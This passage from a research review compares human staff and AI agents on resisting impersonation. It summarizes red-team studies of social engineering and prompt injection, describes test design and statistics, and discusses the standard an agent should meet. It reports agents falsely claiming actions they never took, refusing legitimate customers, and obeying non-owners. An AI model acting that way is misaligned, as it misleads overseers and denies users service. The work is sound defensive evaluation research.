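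The FCC's rules for mobile carriers apply the same idea to human staff by hiding protected data from them until a caller has passed a check. A fair comparison must therefore give staff and agents the same access to account data. If staff can see the whole record and agents can only send queries, a lower rate for agents may be due entirely to the software. The software also has to work correctly, as the Instagram incident showed.

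Some callers logged in with valid credentials and then tried to gain more than their account allowed, such as a higher credit limit. A correct identity check cannot catch this attack, because the caller lies about permission, not identity. Restricting agents' access so that they could only send queries lowered the attack's success rate for all seven models, but never to zero. Some of the successes may be due to the simulated bank's tool for raising credit limits, which had a test mode that could approve requests automatically.

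Two other features of the design make the rates hard to apply elsewhere. The agents were instructed never to refuse help or send customers to another channel, which discouraged the caution a real help desk would want. In the conversations about private data, the attackers had valid credentials and the judge counted any disclosure of personal details as a leak, so some of the leaks may have been information that the account holder was entitled to hear.

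### The missing number of attempts

Li and colleagues describe ten attempts by each of five attacker characters, which gives 50 attempts per type of attack for each model. Every rate must then be a multiple of 2%, but the lowest rate for bypassing the identity check is 9.2%, which would mean an impossible 4.6 successes.

All seven direct-access rates for identity checks are consistent with 250 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 9.2% would be 23 successes, and Qwen2 Audio's 18.0% would be 45. But some rates for other attacks, such as 9.5% and 27.8%, don't correspond to a whole number of successes in either 50 or 250 attempts. The number of attempts is therefore uncertain, and it affects which conclusions the results can support.

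| | If 50 attempts | If 250 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for 9.2% | 4% to 20% | 6% to 13% |
| 95% interval for 18.0% | 10% to 31% | 14% to 23% |
| Upper limit when no attempt succeeds | 6% | 1.2% |

The best and worst models clearly differ with 250 attempts, but with 50 the intervals overlap so much that chance could explain the gap. The study's text also gives 20.8% as the highest rate for bypassing the identity check, although the highest rate in the main results is 18.0%. The 20.8% figure matches a separate run in which a different language model played the attacker.

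The direction of the main finding is more certain than its size. In all seven models, the rate fell from at least 9% to zero when they lost direct access, and chance is very unlikely to produce that pattern with either number of attempts.

### How well the attacker prepares

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested personal agents, which manage a user's money, messages and passwords. The attacker sent text messages while posing as someone the user might trust, such as a relative. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the system's logs showed that the agent had made an unauthorized transfer or leaked a credential.

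Human-written attacks succeeded 84.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the best set written by a language model. Both figures apply only to Qwen3-8B, a small open model that was the least resistant of the eleven on the Chinese tasks. People wrote the plans but GPT-5.4 conducted the conversations, so the figures don't compare human attackers with AI attackers.

The human writers spent about an hour on each plan, drew on real fraud cases and consulted anti-fraud specialists. The model-written plans were less believable because they included requests for unrealistic sums too early and facts that did not appear in the user's records. A tester who relied on such plans could report that an agent gives in to about 30% of attempts, when carefully prepared attempts would succeed more than 80% of the time.

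Callers' preparation affects results in the same way when the targets are people. If trained specialists phone a company's staff while a language model improvises attacks on the company's AI agent, the agent will tend to look safer than the staff even if both are equally easy to deceive.

Human attackers also did better than the automated one in a small follow-up by Li and colleagues, in which three participants tried to get past the identity check of agents with direct access to records. They had a higher success rate against all seven models, averaging 17.7% compared with 13.5%. Li and colleagues do not give the number of human attempts, and three people are too few to represent skilled callers. For other types of attack, people did better against some models and worse against others.

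A live attacker brings skill and can also reply to an agent's objections. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as agents in several roles, including customer support with the power to issue refunds and change email addresses. The support agents failed 4.0% of the identity tests when no customer took part in the conversation, and 16.9% when a language model played the customer. A test that gives an agent a single written request may therefore understate how often it would fail against a live caller.

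The 16.9% figure covers only three tasks, including one in which the customer is genuine and passes verification, so it is not a false acceptance rate. If agents handled that customer correctly every time, the failure rate for the two forged requests would be about 25%. The published totals are also inconsistent, because 14 models, 35 tasks and five runs should give 2,450 trials for each setting, not the reported 1,960. In separate runs on nine of the models, agents failed only 5.4% of the same identity tasks with a simulated customer, so the choice of models may matter as much as the presence of a caller.

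Aleksandrov and colleagues scored the identity tasks only from records of refunds and account changes, so an agent that refused a refund but revealed the customer's details would have passed.

### Differences between models and instructions

On the Chinese tasks of He and colleagues, the success rate ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6, the newest model in the test, to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B. GPT-6's rate is based on 27 of 160 tasks, with a 95% interval of 12% to 23%. No single figure represents AI agents in general, so a company needs a rate for the model it uses.

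The success rate of attacks on a model can also differ between languages. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded on 18.1% of the Chinese tasks and 43.1% of the English ones. He and colleagues concluded that resistance depends on language and culture, but they designed the two sets of tasks separately, so the English attacks may have been harder for that model to resist. Across the ten models they tested in English, the success rate ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%.

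In half of the tasks, the agent had no reliable way to check the attacker's story, because the user's contacts were unreachable or an accomplice answered for them. Attacks succeeded much more often in these tasks, so the overall success rates include some attacks that even a good verification procedure would not stop. But agents also often failed to use the checks they had. No model verified more than about a third of the suspicious claims it encountered, and the attacker succeeded against Qwen3-8B in 72.5% of the easiest tasks, where every check was available.

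Explicit safety instructions helped, as they did for people in the first section's experiment with an AI caller. When He and colleagues added such instructions, the success rate against GPT-5.4 fell from 18.1% to 0.6% in Chinese and from 43.1% to 16.3% in English. But part of GPT-5.4's resistance came from refusing too many requests, including legitimate ones. In a separate check, it refused 45% of legitimate requests without the instructions and 55% with them.

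In one version of the Chinese tasks, the attacker's messages also contained commands addressed directly to the agent, and this changed which model looked safer. The success rate against GPT-5.4 rose to 68.8%, while the rate against Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 35.0% to 15.6%, apparently because the commands made it more cautious. Human employees have no obvious equivalent to the weakness these commands exploit, so a test that includes such commands measures something other than susceptibility to a false identity, and testers should report those attempts separately.

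### Calling someone verified and giving them access

An agent can accept a false identity claim without giving the person anything. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five AI assistants that the user was one of their developers. All five rejected the unsupported claim. When the user asked to be tested, Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote questions, judged the answers and accepted the user as a developer. ChatGPT also asked questions but maintained that the answers could show only knowledge, not identity, and Claude declined to run a test.

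The three assistants that accepted the claim had no record to check the answers against, so a well-informed stranger could have passed. Qwen and Mistral still said that the user's new status gave no extra access, and Llama kept refusing requests for secrets such as access keys. What Qwen and Mistral said is limited evidence, because an assistant's statement about its permissions does not show what it would do with a tool that could change an account. Abbas and Xu report only one result for each assistant, so three acceptances out of five do not establish a success rate.

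A wrong verdict could still do harm later, for example if a company's software stored "verified" in a customer's file and another agent or a clerk relied on it. Abbas and Xu did not observe this, but some IRS employees in 2004 relied on their managers' approval in a similar way. Testers should record a false confirmation as a separate type of failure, and count a forged request as granted only if the caller obtains the information or action.

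An agent's description of its own actions is not reliable evidence of the outcome either. Meyer and colleagues found at least 27 failures in which an agent's description of its actions, or of the card's state, did not match the system's records. In the Chinese tasks, He and colleagues counted 54 false claims by GPT-6 to have taken an action, and 195 by Opus 4.6. In one of their examples, an agent said it had called the police but had not used any tool to do so. Testers should therefore check the account itself, as the Princeton researchers checked the phones.

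### Whether the forged claim made the difference

An agent that grants a forged request might have granted it without any claim of authority. Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, tested this with Qwen3-4B, a very small model. One agent prepared a short report for a user, and another agent pressed it to publish the report without the user's approval. In half the cases, the second agent also claimed authority.

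The claim made no measurable difference. The first agent asked to publish in all 60 cases with the claim and in all 60 without it, so the claim had no room to raise that rate. In a related test, the agent never marked an unsupported fact as verified, with or without the claim. These results don't rule out that claims of authority affect the model.

Unauthorized requests rose from 26 of 60 to 58 of 60 when the second agent cited an earlier, limited agreement as a reason to proceed. The agreement and the user's permissions were the same in both conditions. A test limited to false job titles would have missed this weakness.

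Every agent in Boots was who it claimed to be, so the paper did not test false identities. In a separate comparison, unauthorized requests rose from 47.5% to 76.3% when the first agent received information about a report's source. They fell to 15% when it instead received instructions and results that helped it check both the evidence and the user's permission. These figures count what the agent tried to do, since a separate program could block unauthorized publication in every case.

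The success rates in the IRS and Princeton tests measure how often the whole call worked, but not how much the false claim contributed, because all the callers within each test made the same claim. To isolate the claim's effect, a tester would need some callers to make the same request without it.

### What contests and case studies add

Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, analyzed a public contest in which participants sent 1.8 million attacks to 22 AI agents and got them to break their rules more than 60,000 times. About 3% of attacks succeeded, but this is not the success rate of an ordinary forged request, because participants could keep trying until something worked and many of the attacks did not involve a false identity. As with the DEF CON contests, the total depends on how people competed as well as how well the targets resisted.

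*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a smaller exercise in which twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had their own email accounts and files. Its eleven case studies include agents obeying people who were not their owners. The cases show how these failures happen, but they don't establish how common the failures are without a count of comparable attempts.

Both sources are more useful for choosing what to test than for setting a baseline. A tester can turn a failure from either source into a standard request, repeat it many times, and report how often the agent grants it.

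## Designing a test that people and AI agents both take

In 2007, auditors posing as help desk staff phoned IRS employees and persuaded 60% of them to change their passwords. In 2026, voice agents at a simulated bank gave in to at most 1 of 33 calls (3%) from someone posing as a bank employee. Almost everything else about the two tests differed, so these figures can't show that agents are 20 times harder to deceive than people.

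| | IRS staff, 2007 | Bank voice agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Change your own password | Disclose or change a customer's card details |
| Rule | Never accept a password by phone | Verify the caller first |
| Last reminder of the rule | Up to a year earlier | In the instructions for every call |
| Caller | A person | A language model |
| Channel | Office phone, during other work | Audio link, with no other work |
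| Knew it was a test | No | Nobody measured this |

The bank's agents also had an easy way to refuse, because Meyer and colleagues instructed them to refer any caller who failed verification to a published phone number. An IRS employee called by a supposed technician may have had to improvise a refusal.

Mismatched tests can also make agents look much worse than people. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) compares human failure rates of about 9% to 20% in phishing simulations with rates above 97% for AI agents that handle email. But the researchers got the agents' figure by using instructions optimized to make the agents fail, whereas the people received ordinary simulations.

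A difference between people and machines can disappear when the test conditions are more equal. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) repeated a comparison of how people and software recognize objects. When they adapted the experiment to treat both sides more fairly, they no longer found the gap that earlier work had reported.

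### Two studies that tried the same tricks on both

Researchers have already tested people and agents on the same deceptive website features, called dark patterns. These are page designs that steer visitors into choices they did not intend, such as buying a paid extra that the site has already ticked. The tests don't involve impersonation, so their rates can't serve as a baseline for forged calls, but the test designs are useful models.

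Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, gave 200 people recruited online the same tasks, instructions and interface as six AI agents, without telling the participants about the tricks in the pages. They also built trick-free control versions of the generated pages. On those versions, people and agents completed nearly every task and never made the unwanted choice, so the tricks caused the failures.

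Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *SusBench*, inserted dark patterns into 55 real shopping and service websites and tested 29 people and five agents.

| Test | People deceived | Agents deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Cuvin and colleagues, generated pages | 31.0% | 59.6% to 78.5% |
| Cuvin and colleagues, copies of real pages | 33.4% | 55.0% to 71.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | 32.5% | 31.7% to 37.6% |

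People fell for about a third of the tricks in every row, while agents fell for roughly twice that share in one study and about the same share in the other. GPT-5, which was tested in both, fell for 70.8% of the tricks on the generated pages and 31.7% in the test by Guo and colleagues. The cause of this difference is unclear because the studies used different tricks and different software to connect the model to the browser. Fake signs of popularity, for example, worked on agents in at least 60% of attempts in one study and under 8% in the other.

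A matched test is fair to people and AI agents only on the scenarios it contains, so testers should use many scenarios, preferably based on real incidents, and publish results for each one.

Guo and colleagues found no statistically significant overall difference between people and agents, but this doesn't prove the two were equally easy to deceive. With around 300 attempts per group, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 11 percentage points and would often miss a smaller one.

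Their results also suggest that what an agent can see matters as much as which model it runs on. Claude Sonnet 4 avoided 93% of pop-up ads when it received the page's code along with screenshots, but only 66% with screenshots alone. For ads disguised as ordinary buttons, it did worse with the code (47%) than without it (84%). Neither difference was significant after correction for the many comparisons. In the recordings, the code made a faint close button easy to find, but the software's outline around a disguised button left out the word "Advertisement" above it, which may explain the two results.

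### Fix the outcome, then the rules and tools

Before the first call, testers should write down exactly what counts as a success, such as "the worker or agent sends a password reset link to an address that is not on file." They should also decide beforehand what result would change the company's plans. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge in AI models, asks developers to state which results would rule a concern in or out. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a general checklist for AI evaluations, calls for a plan that outsiders can verify before the test starts. Without such a plan, testers who dislike a result can redefine success afterward.

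Staff and AI agents need the same verification procedure, tools and fictitious customer records. Staff should have the procedure open on their screens, because agents have it in their instructions. A second group of staff can work from memory, to represent the current workforce.

People and AI agents also have to work under the same software limits. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of voice agents for a utility company, the software blocks access to customer records until the caller passes verification. If both groups have that block, an impostor who fails verification gets no records from either, and testers learn little about how the groups respond to pressure. Testers can separate the effect of the block from the groups' own responses by running some calls with the block and some without it.

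Test designers also need to specify what the impostor knows. *Multimodal-SEA* (2026) does this for AI agents with four levels of difficulty across 152 scenarios. At the two lowest levels, the attacker knows little about the user and the agent can check the story independently. At the third, the attacker knows details such as the user's transactions or medical history, and the agent can't check the story. At the fourth, accomplices back up the story. The levels describe realistic situations, but the third changes two things at once, so a higher success rate there could come from the attacker's knowledge or from the missing check. A test of call-center work should vary the two separately.

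### Recruit working staff and give them the same callers

The people in the test should do the job for a living. Cuvin and colleagues could use online volunteers because anyone can shop on a website, but a volunteer who has never handled an account reset would be a poor substitute for a call-center worker. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, advise researchers to decide whether to compare software with novices, experts or both, and to keep members of the research team out of the human group. McCaslin and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper by K. Wei and others, say developers often claim a model beats the average human without defining how expert those humans were.

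How testers treat the staff also affects the result. Under *STREAM*, testers should describe the sample, how they recruited it and how they elicited human performance. Workers who are bored, badly paid or unsure of the software may do worse than they would in their normal work, which would make the agent look better than it should. Cowley and colleagues recommend running a small pilot to check that people understand the task and find the pay fair, then randomizing the order of trials for each person.

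*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* describes the same problem as a difference between performance and competence: a low score may reflect how testers gave the task instead of what the person or machine can do. This also applies to a voice agent, which may refuse a genuine customer because it misheard a spelled-out name, even though its judgment was sound. Testers can find such cases by comparing the recording with the agent's transcript.

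The test's designers need to decide whether to include fatigue, since it affects people but not software. Short sessions are fairer for comparing how well people and AI agents judge callers. If the company wants to predict what would happen on a real night shift, the test should include fatigue.

Each caller should make equal numbers of calls to staff and agents, so that a gifted caller raises both success rates instead of one. Ideally, callers don't know whether a person or an agent has answered, since they may press a machine harder than someone who sounds upset. This is easy to hide in text chat. On the phone, testers could pass staff and agents through the same synthetic voice, though that would make the staff less natural to talk to. If hiding it isn't practical, a computer should assign each call at random just before it begins, so that callers can't save their best stories for one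 group.

*VAmoS Part Deux* warns that its simulated caller can depart from its instructions, and human callers can too. Testers should therefore confirm from the recording that the caller made the request and used only the permitted facts. They should do this without knowing how the call ended, because otherwise they may discard only the calls whose results they dislike.

### Mix forged and genuine calls

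Most people who phone a call center are who they say they are. If half the callers in a test are impostors, staff will soon suspect everyone, which lowers their false acceptance rate and raises their false refusal rate. An agent that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones cannot notice the ratio, so the unrealistic share of impostors would distort only the human result.

The true share of calls that come from impostors may be far below 1%, but a test at that rate would take too many calls. One forged call in 20 is a workable compromise. Testers can check whether the rate affects the results by giving some staff one forged call in 50 and comparing the two groups.

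The genuine callers, usually played by actors, should be as difficult as real customers. Some should forget a PIN, call from a new phone or lose patience. If every genuine caller answers perfectly, a worker or agent can score well by refusing anyone who hesitates. The company can use its records to see how many callers usually fail a first check.

Staff and agents also need to be able to send a caller to a stronger check instead of granting or refusing the request. Without that option, the test would force a choice that a good procedure avoids. Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It’s the deceiver and the receiver*, included a similar option in their test with genuine and phishing emails, where people could keep a message, trash it or seek further information.

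### Score actions and disclosures from the logs

The test should use account records to determine whether the impostor got the change. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, 54.2% of the calls that the simulated caller considered successful failed a check that covered both what the agent said and what it did. The caller could only hear what the agent said. Human staff can also promise a reset and then forget to save it.

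Disclosures should be scored separately. They usually appear only in the conversation, so someone has to read or listen to it. Reviewers should work from transcripts that don't identify the speaker as a person or an agent, and at least two reviewers should score a sample independently.

The testers should then publish a file with one line per call. Each line should give codes for the worker or model, the caller and the scenario, and record whether the request was forged and what happened. Readers can then calculate any rate they want and measure how alike the results are within each worker or scenario. *STREAM* also calls for an explanation of any differences between the human and AI tests. Some differences, such as an agent's ability to search records instantly, will remain even in a careful design.

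### How many calls the test needs

The number of calls depends on how small a difference the test should detect. Testers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference really exists. For two true rates p₁ and p₂, with p̄ as their average, each group needs about

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit for false alarms, and the 0.84 sets the power. For rates of 35% and 20%, the numerator is about 3.10 and the denominator is 0.0225, which gives 138 forged attempts per group.

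| Rates to tell apart | Forged attempts per group |
|---|---|
| 35% and 5% | 27 |
| 35% and 20% | 138 |
| 10% and 5% | 435 |
| 35% and 30% | 1,377 |

These numbers apply only if calls are independent, but one worker's calls will resemble each other. The correction from the first section multiplies the required number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the number of forged calls per worker and ρ measures how alike those calls are. With six forged calls per worker and an illustrative ρ of 0.1, the 138 attempts become 207, which requires about 35 workers. If one call in 20 is forged, each worker takes 120 calls, or ten hours of work at five minutes per call. That is expensive but realistic for a large company or a university with a grant.

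For agents, more calls may not solve the problem. Suppose testers make 138 forged calls to three models, 46 each, to draw conclusions about AI agents in general. At the same ρ, those calls carry as much information as 25 independent ones. An unlimited number of calls to three models would carry no more information than 30 independent ones, and exceeding that limit requires testing more models.

A company that tests only the model it plans to use doesn't have to generalize to others. But repeated calls will still be alike if they use the same few scenarios, so the company needs many scenarios instead of many repeats. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) handled this clustering with a bootstrap. They resampled the questions 2,000 times, keeping all the conversations about each question together, and used the spread of the results as the confidence interval.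 The same method works for calls grouped by worker or scenario.

### Separating good judgment from caution

Imagine that the test produces these invented results.

| | Genuine requests granted | Forged requests granted |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 190 of 200 (95%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |
| Agent | 140 of 200 (70%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |

The agent lets in far fewer impostors than the staff do, but it also refuses 30% of genuine customers, compared with 5% for the staff. It may be better at telling impostors from customers, or it may just refuse more callers. Signal detection theory can distinguish between these explanations.

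In the theory, each caller has a score for how genuine they seem to the worker or agent who takes the call. Genuine callers score higher on average, but the groups overlap because some customers forget their details and some impostors prepare well. The worker or agent grants the request if the score is above a threshold. In the simplest version, each group's scores form a bell curve, and the two curves have the same width.

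The discrimination score, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. A score of 0 means that someone can't tell the groups apart at all. Nobody can observe the impressions, but the distance follows from the two acceptance rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of genuine requests granted, and F is the false acceptance rate. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84%, 1.645 for 95% and −1.645 for 5%.

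For the staff, z(95%) is 1.645 and z(35%) is −0.385, so d′ is 2.03. For the agent, z(70%) is 0.524 and z(5%) is −1.645, so d′ is 2.17. The staff and the agent therefore tell genuine calls from forged ones almost equally well. With 200 genuine and 200 forged calls in each group, the 95% interval for the difference of 0.14 runs from about −0.35 to 0.63, even before any correction for clustering.

The staff and the agent apply different thresholds. A second score, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures caution. It is −0.63 for the staff, who lean toward granting requests, and +0.56 for the agent, which leans toward refusing them.

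The staff grant 35% of forged requests and the agent grants 5%, almost entirely because the agent is more cautious. If the agent were lenient enough to serve 95% of genuine customers, as the staff do, it would also grant 30% of forged requests. If the staff were strict enough to grant only 5% of forged requests, they would serve 65% of genuine customers, compared with the agent's 70%.

The better threshold depends partly on how many impostors call. If ten of 1,000 callers were impostors, the agent would stop three more of them than the staff would, but it would also refuse about 250 more genuine customers.

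Basta and colleagues tested seven models as customer-support agents in 30 account-recovery scenarios, where a system message reported whether the user had passed verification. Ministral 8B, a small model, was extremely cautious. It changed an account without valid verification in only 12 of 960 conversations (1.3%). That rate alone would make it look very secure, but it also refused 50.4% of verified users and falsely told 20.0% of all verified users that it had made the change.

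Five of the other models made no unverified changes in 960 conversations each and served at least 98% of verified users. These results are better than a real call center could expect, because the system message already specified whether to believe the caller, which is the difficult part. For these models, the researchers also kept only scenarios that the model handled correctly before any pressure began. Another small model, Ministral 3B, made the change in 36% of the unverified conversations in which users claimed authority, but in no more than 5% under any other kind of pressure.

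Instructions can change how cautious a model is without improving its judgment. In a separate experiment by Basta and colleagues, users challenged the models' answers to test questions, and an added instruction told the models to change an answer only for good reasons. When users claimed authority, the instruction reduced how often Llama 3.3 gave in to wrong challenges from 97% to 11%, but it also reduced how often the model accepted correct ones from 99% to 38%. Of the three models given the instruction, only Llama got better at telling correct challenges from wrong ones, and part of its gain may reflect how poorly it started.

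Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, lowered the threshold for acting in several open models by adjusting their internal activity. This did not significantly change how well the models recognized when action made sense. If the same holds for call-center agents, a company could tune an overcautious agent this way, but an agent with a low d′ would need better evidence about callers, for example from a stronger check.

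A single accuracy score doesn't show this distinction. In *Email fraud*, people judged 68% of emails correctly on average, which could result from too much trust or too little. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) shows the two patterns in one phishing task. A language model caught every phishing email, but 40% of the emails it flagged were genuine. People caught 91%, and 27% of the emails they flagged were genuine. The 40% and 27% depend on the mix of emails, since a larger share of the emails flagged by the same reader would be genuine in an inbox with fewer phishing messages. The rates H and F don't depend directly on the mix, although people may change their threshold when they notice it.

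The d′ score assumes bell curves of equal width, an assumption Basta and colleagues say they did not test in their data. It also becomes infinite when a group grants every genuine request or no forged ones, so analysts usually add 0.5 to the number of requests granted and 1 to the total number of requests, separately for genuine and forged requests. Reports should therefore give H and F, with their counts, next to d′.

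### Suspicion of the test

A worker who suspects a test will probably be more careful than usual. Of the 29 participants in the study by Guo and colleagues, four (14%) suspected that the researchers had planted the tricks. One noticed similar designs on different websites, and said that visiting just one site would not have made them suspicious. Impostors in a call-center test should therefore vary their stories and requests.

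In some studies, participants know the purpose from the start. Those in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age*, for example, knew that some of the emails they were about to rate were phishing. Their scores measure how well people can spot fraud when they are looking for it, not how often they notice it during ordinary work.

AI agents can also treat a request as a test. In one *Agents of Chaos* case, two agents received an email that tried to manipulate them. One replied, "If this is a test of whether I'll fall for social engineering: I won't." Both refused and treated the outcome as a clear success, but neither seriously considered that the email's claim might be true. An agent that responds this way could do very well on forged requests and badly on genuine ones, which is another reason to include both in the test.

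Testers can check whether participants suspected a test by interviewing staff afterward and searching the agents' messages and reasoning for mentions of one. But a model may react to signs of a test without mentioning them, and a worker who refused an impostor may claim afterward to have known it was a test. Excluding everyone who reports suspicion could therefore bias the result, because it would remove mainly people who refused.

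An experiment can show more clearly whether suspicion affects the results. Testers can warn a random half of the staff, and half of the agents through their instructions, that some callers may be testers. If the warning barely changes the results, suspicion probably matters little. If it changes them only for people or only for agents, the comparison between the two holds only for the level of suspicion in that test. *Evaluation Cards* recommends that evaluators run and report such checks for test awareness.

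Realistic details also help, because a model, and perhaps a worker, may guess that an account is fictitious if the customer is named Jane Doe and lives at 123 Main Street.

### Consent and the risk to employees

A simulated shift suits a matched test better than surprise calls to staff at their desks, which give the most natural result but don't allow consent. In the simulation, workers agree to take calls for a fictitious company with invented accounts, so no real customer can lose money or data. People and AI agents can use the same software, and participants can consent to recordings, which the DEF CON organizers could not make. The drawback is that everyone knows they are in a study.

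Participants can remain unaware of the test's exact purpose. Guo and colleagues presented their study as a simulated online shopping experiment. A university ethics board approved it, and participants agreed beforehand to the collection and publication of their anonymized data. Afterward, the researchers explained the deception and the tricks they had used. They had checked every design in advance for language that might cause distress. Callers in a phone test need similar limits, such as a ban on threats and on invented emergencies involving a worker's family.

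After the explanation, workers should be able to withdraw their data, since they did not know what they were agreeing to when they started.

Workers face a risk that shoppers don't, because the test measures how well they do their job. An employer who learned which workers let an impostor in might discipline them or use the result to justify replacing them with the agent. Researchers should recruit through several employers or independently of them, and agree in writing that no employer will see individual results. Replacing names with codes may not hide workers' identities when only five people from one company took part, because colleagues could recognize someone from their shift or years of service. The published file should leave out those details.

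Workers also can't consent as freely when a manager asks them to take part, because they may worry that saying no will look like a lack of confidence or a wish to hide something. Recruiters from outside the company should make the offer, pay at least the usual wage, and not tell the employer who declined.

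## Choosing the standard an agent must meet

Suppose a company's staff grant 35% of forged requests in a matched test and an AI agent grants 2%. Whether 2% is good enough depends on what the company requires. It could require the agent to do as well as the average worker, a trained worker who follows procedure, or the whole human process, including call-backs, supervisors and alarms. It could also set a fixed limit on expected harm, regardless of human performance.

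All four standards have defenders, and an agent can meet one and fail another. The choice matters most when attackers call repeatedly, or when some successful attacks do far more harm than others.

### The average worker

CMSWire, a trade publication about customer experience, argues that a company replacing an employee with a kiosk should tolerate as much failure from the kiosk as it did from the employee. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, also says AI must match or beat the human baseline, but its baseline is customer satisfaction, which would be high for an impostor who gets a password reset.

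In *AI doesn't have to be very good to displace humans* (2015, updated 2023), Luu says that AI in many service jobs should be compared with "apathetic humans in a poorly designed system," rather than with the ideal human that critics of automation often use. His evidence is mostly his own experience, such as a medical appointment that took 32 steps to arrange. He is also largely predicting what companies will accept, rather than judging what they should accept.

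The most developed argument for this standard concerns driverless cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes Nidhi Kalra and David Groves's model of 500 possible futures. In all of them, introducing the cars early saved more lives in the long term than waiting until they were nearly perfect. In one example, introducing cars in 2020 that were 10% safer than the average driver saved 1.1 million lives by 2070, while waiting until 2040 for near-perfect cars saved 580,000. Kalra still thought the best policy probably lay between the two, because a backlash after one crash could halt the industry. RAND discloses that her spouse co-founded a company that develops such vehicles.

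Part of this argument applies to call centers. A company that rejects the agent that grants 2% of impostors' requests because it isn't perfect keeps staff who grant 35%. But the cars in the model improve as they drive, and nobody is trying to make them crash. Impostors look for what works and repeat it, so an agent's average advantage may not last.

The standard is also easy to meet where staff do badly. At two carriers in the Princeton test, staff gave in to 45% of callers who had failed every check, so an agent that gave in to 40% would pass there.

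### A trained worker who follows procedure

OpenAI has come close to endorsing a higher standard. The Decoder reports that it wants users to trust a ChatGPT agent like a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend." For a call center, that would mean comparing the agent with what staff are supposed to do instead of what they usually do.

How well this standard works depends on the procedure. IRS employees who followed their rules would have granted none of the auditors' requests. Staff at the three large carriers in the Princeton test did follow their rules, as far as the researchers could tell, and granted all 30 requests. A company that adopts this standard should therefore first check that its procedure stops impostors when followed correctly.

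### The whole human process

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) states that the most effective real prompt injection attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. These attacks place instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or web page, to make it do something its user did not ask for. OpenAI compares the agent with a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. An employer expects that customers will sometimes mislead this worker, so other systems cap the refunds and flag suspicious messages. OpenAI advises companies to ask what controls they would place on a human in the same job and to place those controls on the agent.

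Such controls developed in response to human weaknesses. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) note that casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do the same task for too long. They argue that AI systems make stranger mistakes and need new safeguards. A company that copies its human controls exactly may therefore protect an agent against fatigue, which doesn't affect it, and fail to catch its actual mistakes.

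Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, also objects to testing an agent alone when people will work with it. He argues that an imperfect agent can still make a process safer if it makes different mistakes from the people and so catches what they miss. His case study uses a laboratory safety test, so it supports the principle but gives no rate for impersonation.

Comparing an agent with the whole process instead of the worker alone can reverse the result. Suppose staff grant 35% of forged requests, but a call-back to the number on file then stops 80% of those, so the process lets through 7%. An agent that grants 10% does better than the staff, but if the company drops the call-back when it installs the agent, more impostors will get in than before.

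### A fixed limit on harm

Some industries set fixed limits on risk, regardless of how well people perform. In aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). AI developers more often measure the risk a system adds to a baseline, and they choose different baselines, including human performance. The paper warns that shifting baselines can hide a steady rise in total risk. In a call center, this could happen if each new agent only had to match the agent before it.

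*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that nobody can answer "How safe is safe enough?" until society has decided which risks it will accept in return for which benefits. It draws on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the mathematical study of risk. A company can't settle that question for society, but it can decide how much loss from impersonation it will accept. Its customers should have a say in that decision because some of the loss falls on them.

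A fixed limit avoids treating a workforce's poor performance as an acceptable target, but staff may exceed the limit too. If a company rejects an agent for exceeding it and keeps a help desk that is more easily deceived, customers are less safe than they would have been with the agent.

### Taking identity out of anyone's judgment

Some security specialists prefer not to rely on a worker or a model to verify a caller's identity. After the Instagram incident, The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* argued that irreversible steps such as a password reset need a check that persuasion can't bypass, such as a confirmation sent to the email address already on file. The article cites a security site that called the incident a "confused deputy" attack, in which an attacker gets a helper with greater permissions to use them on the attacker's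 behalf.

Research on prompt injection supports the same conclusion. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model. The researchers concluded that training models to resist is not enough, and that developers should also limit what agents can do and keep untrusted text from controlling their actions. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI has also written that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

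With a fixed check, a worker or agent can talk to the caller and start the verification, but the software makes the change only if the caller passes. An impostor can no longer get the account by telling a persuasive story, but may still get information that way.

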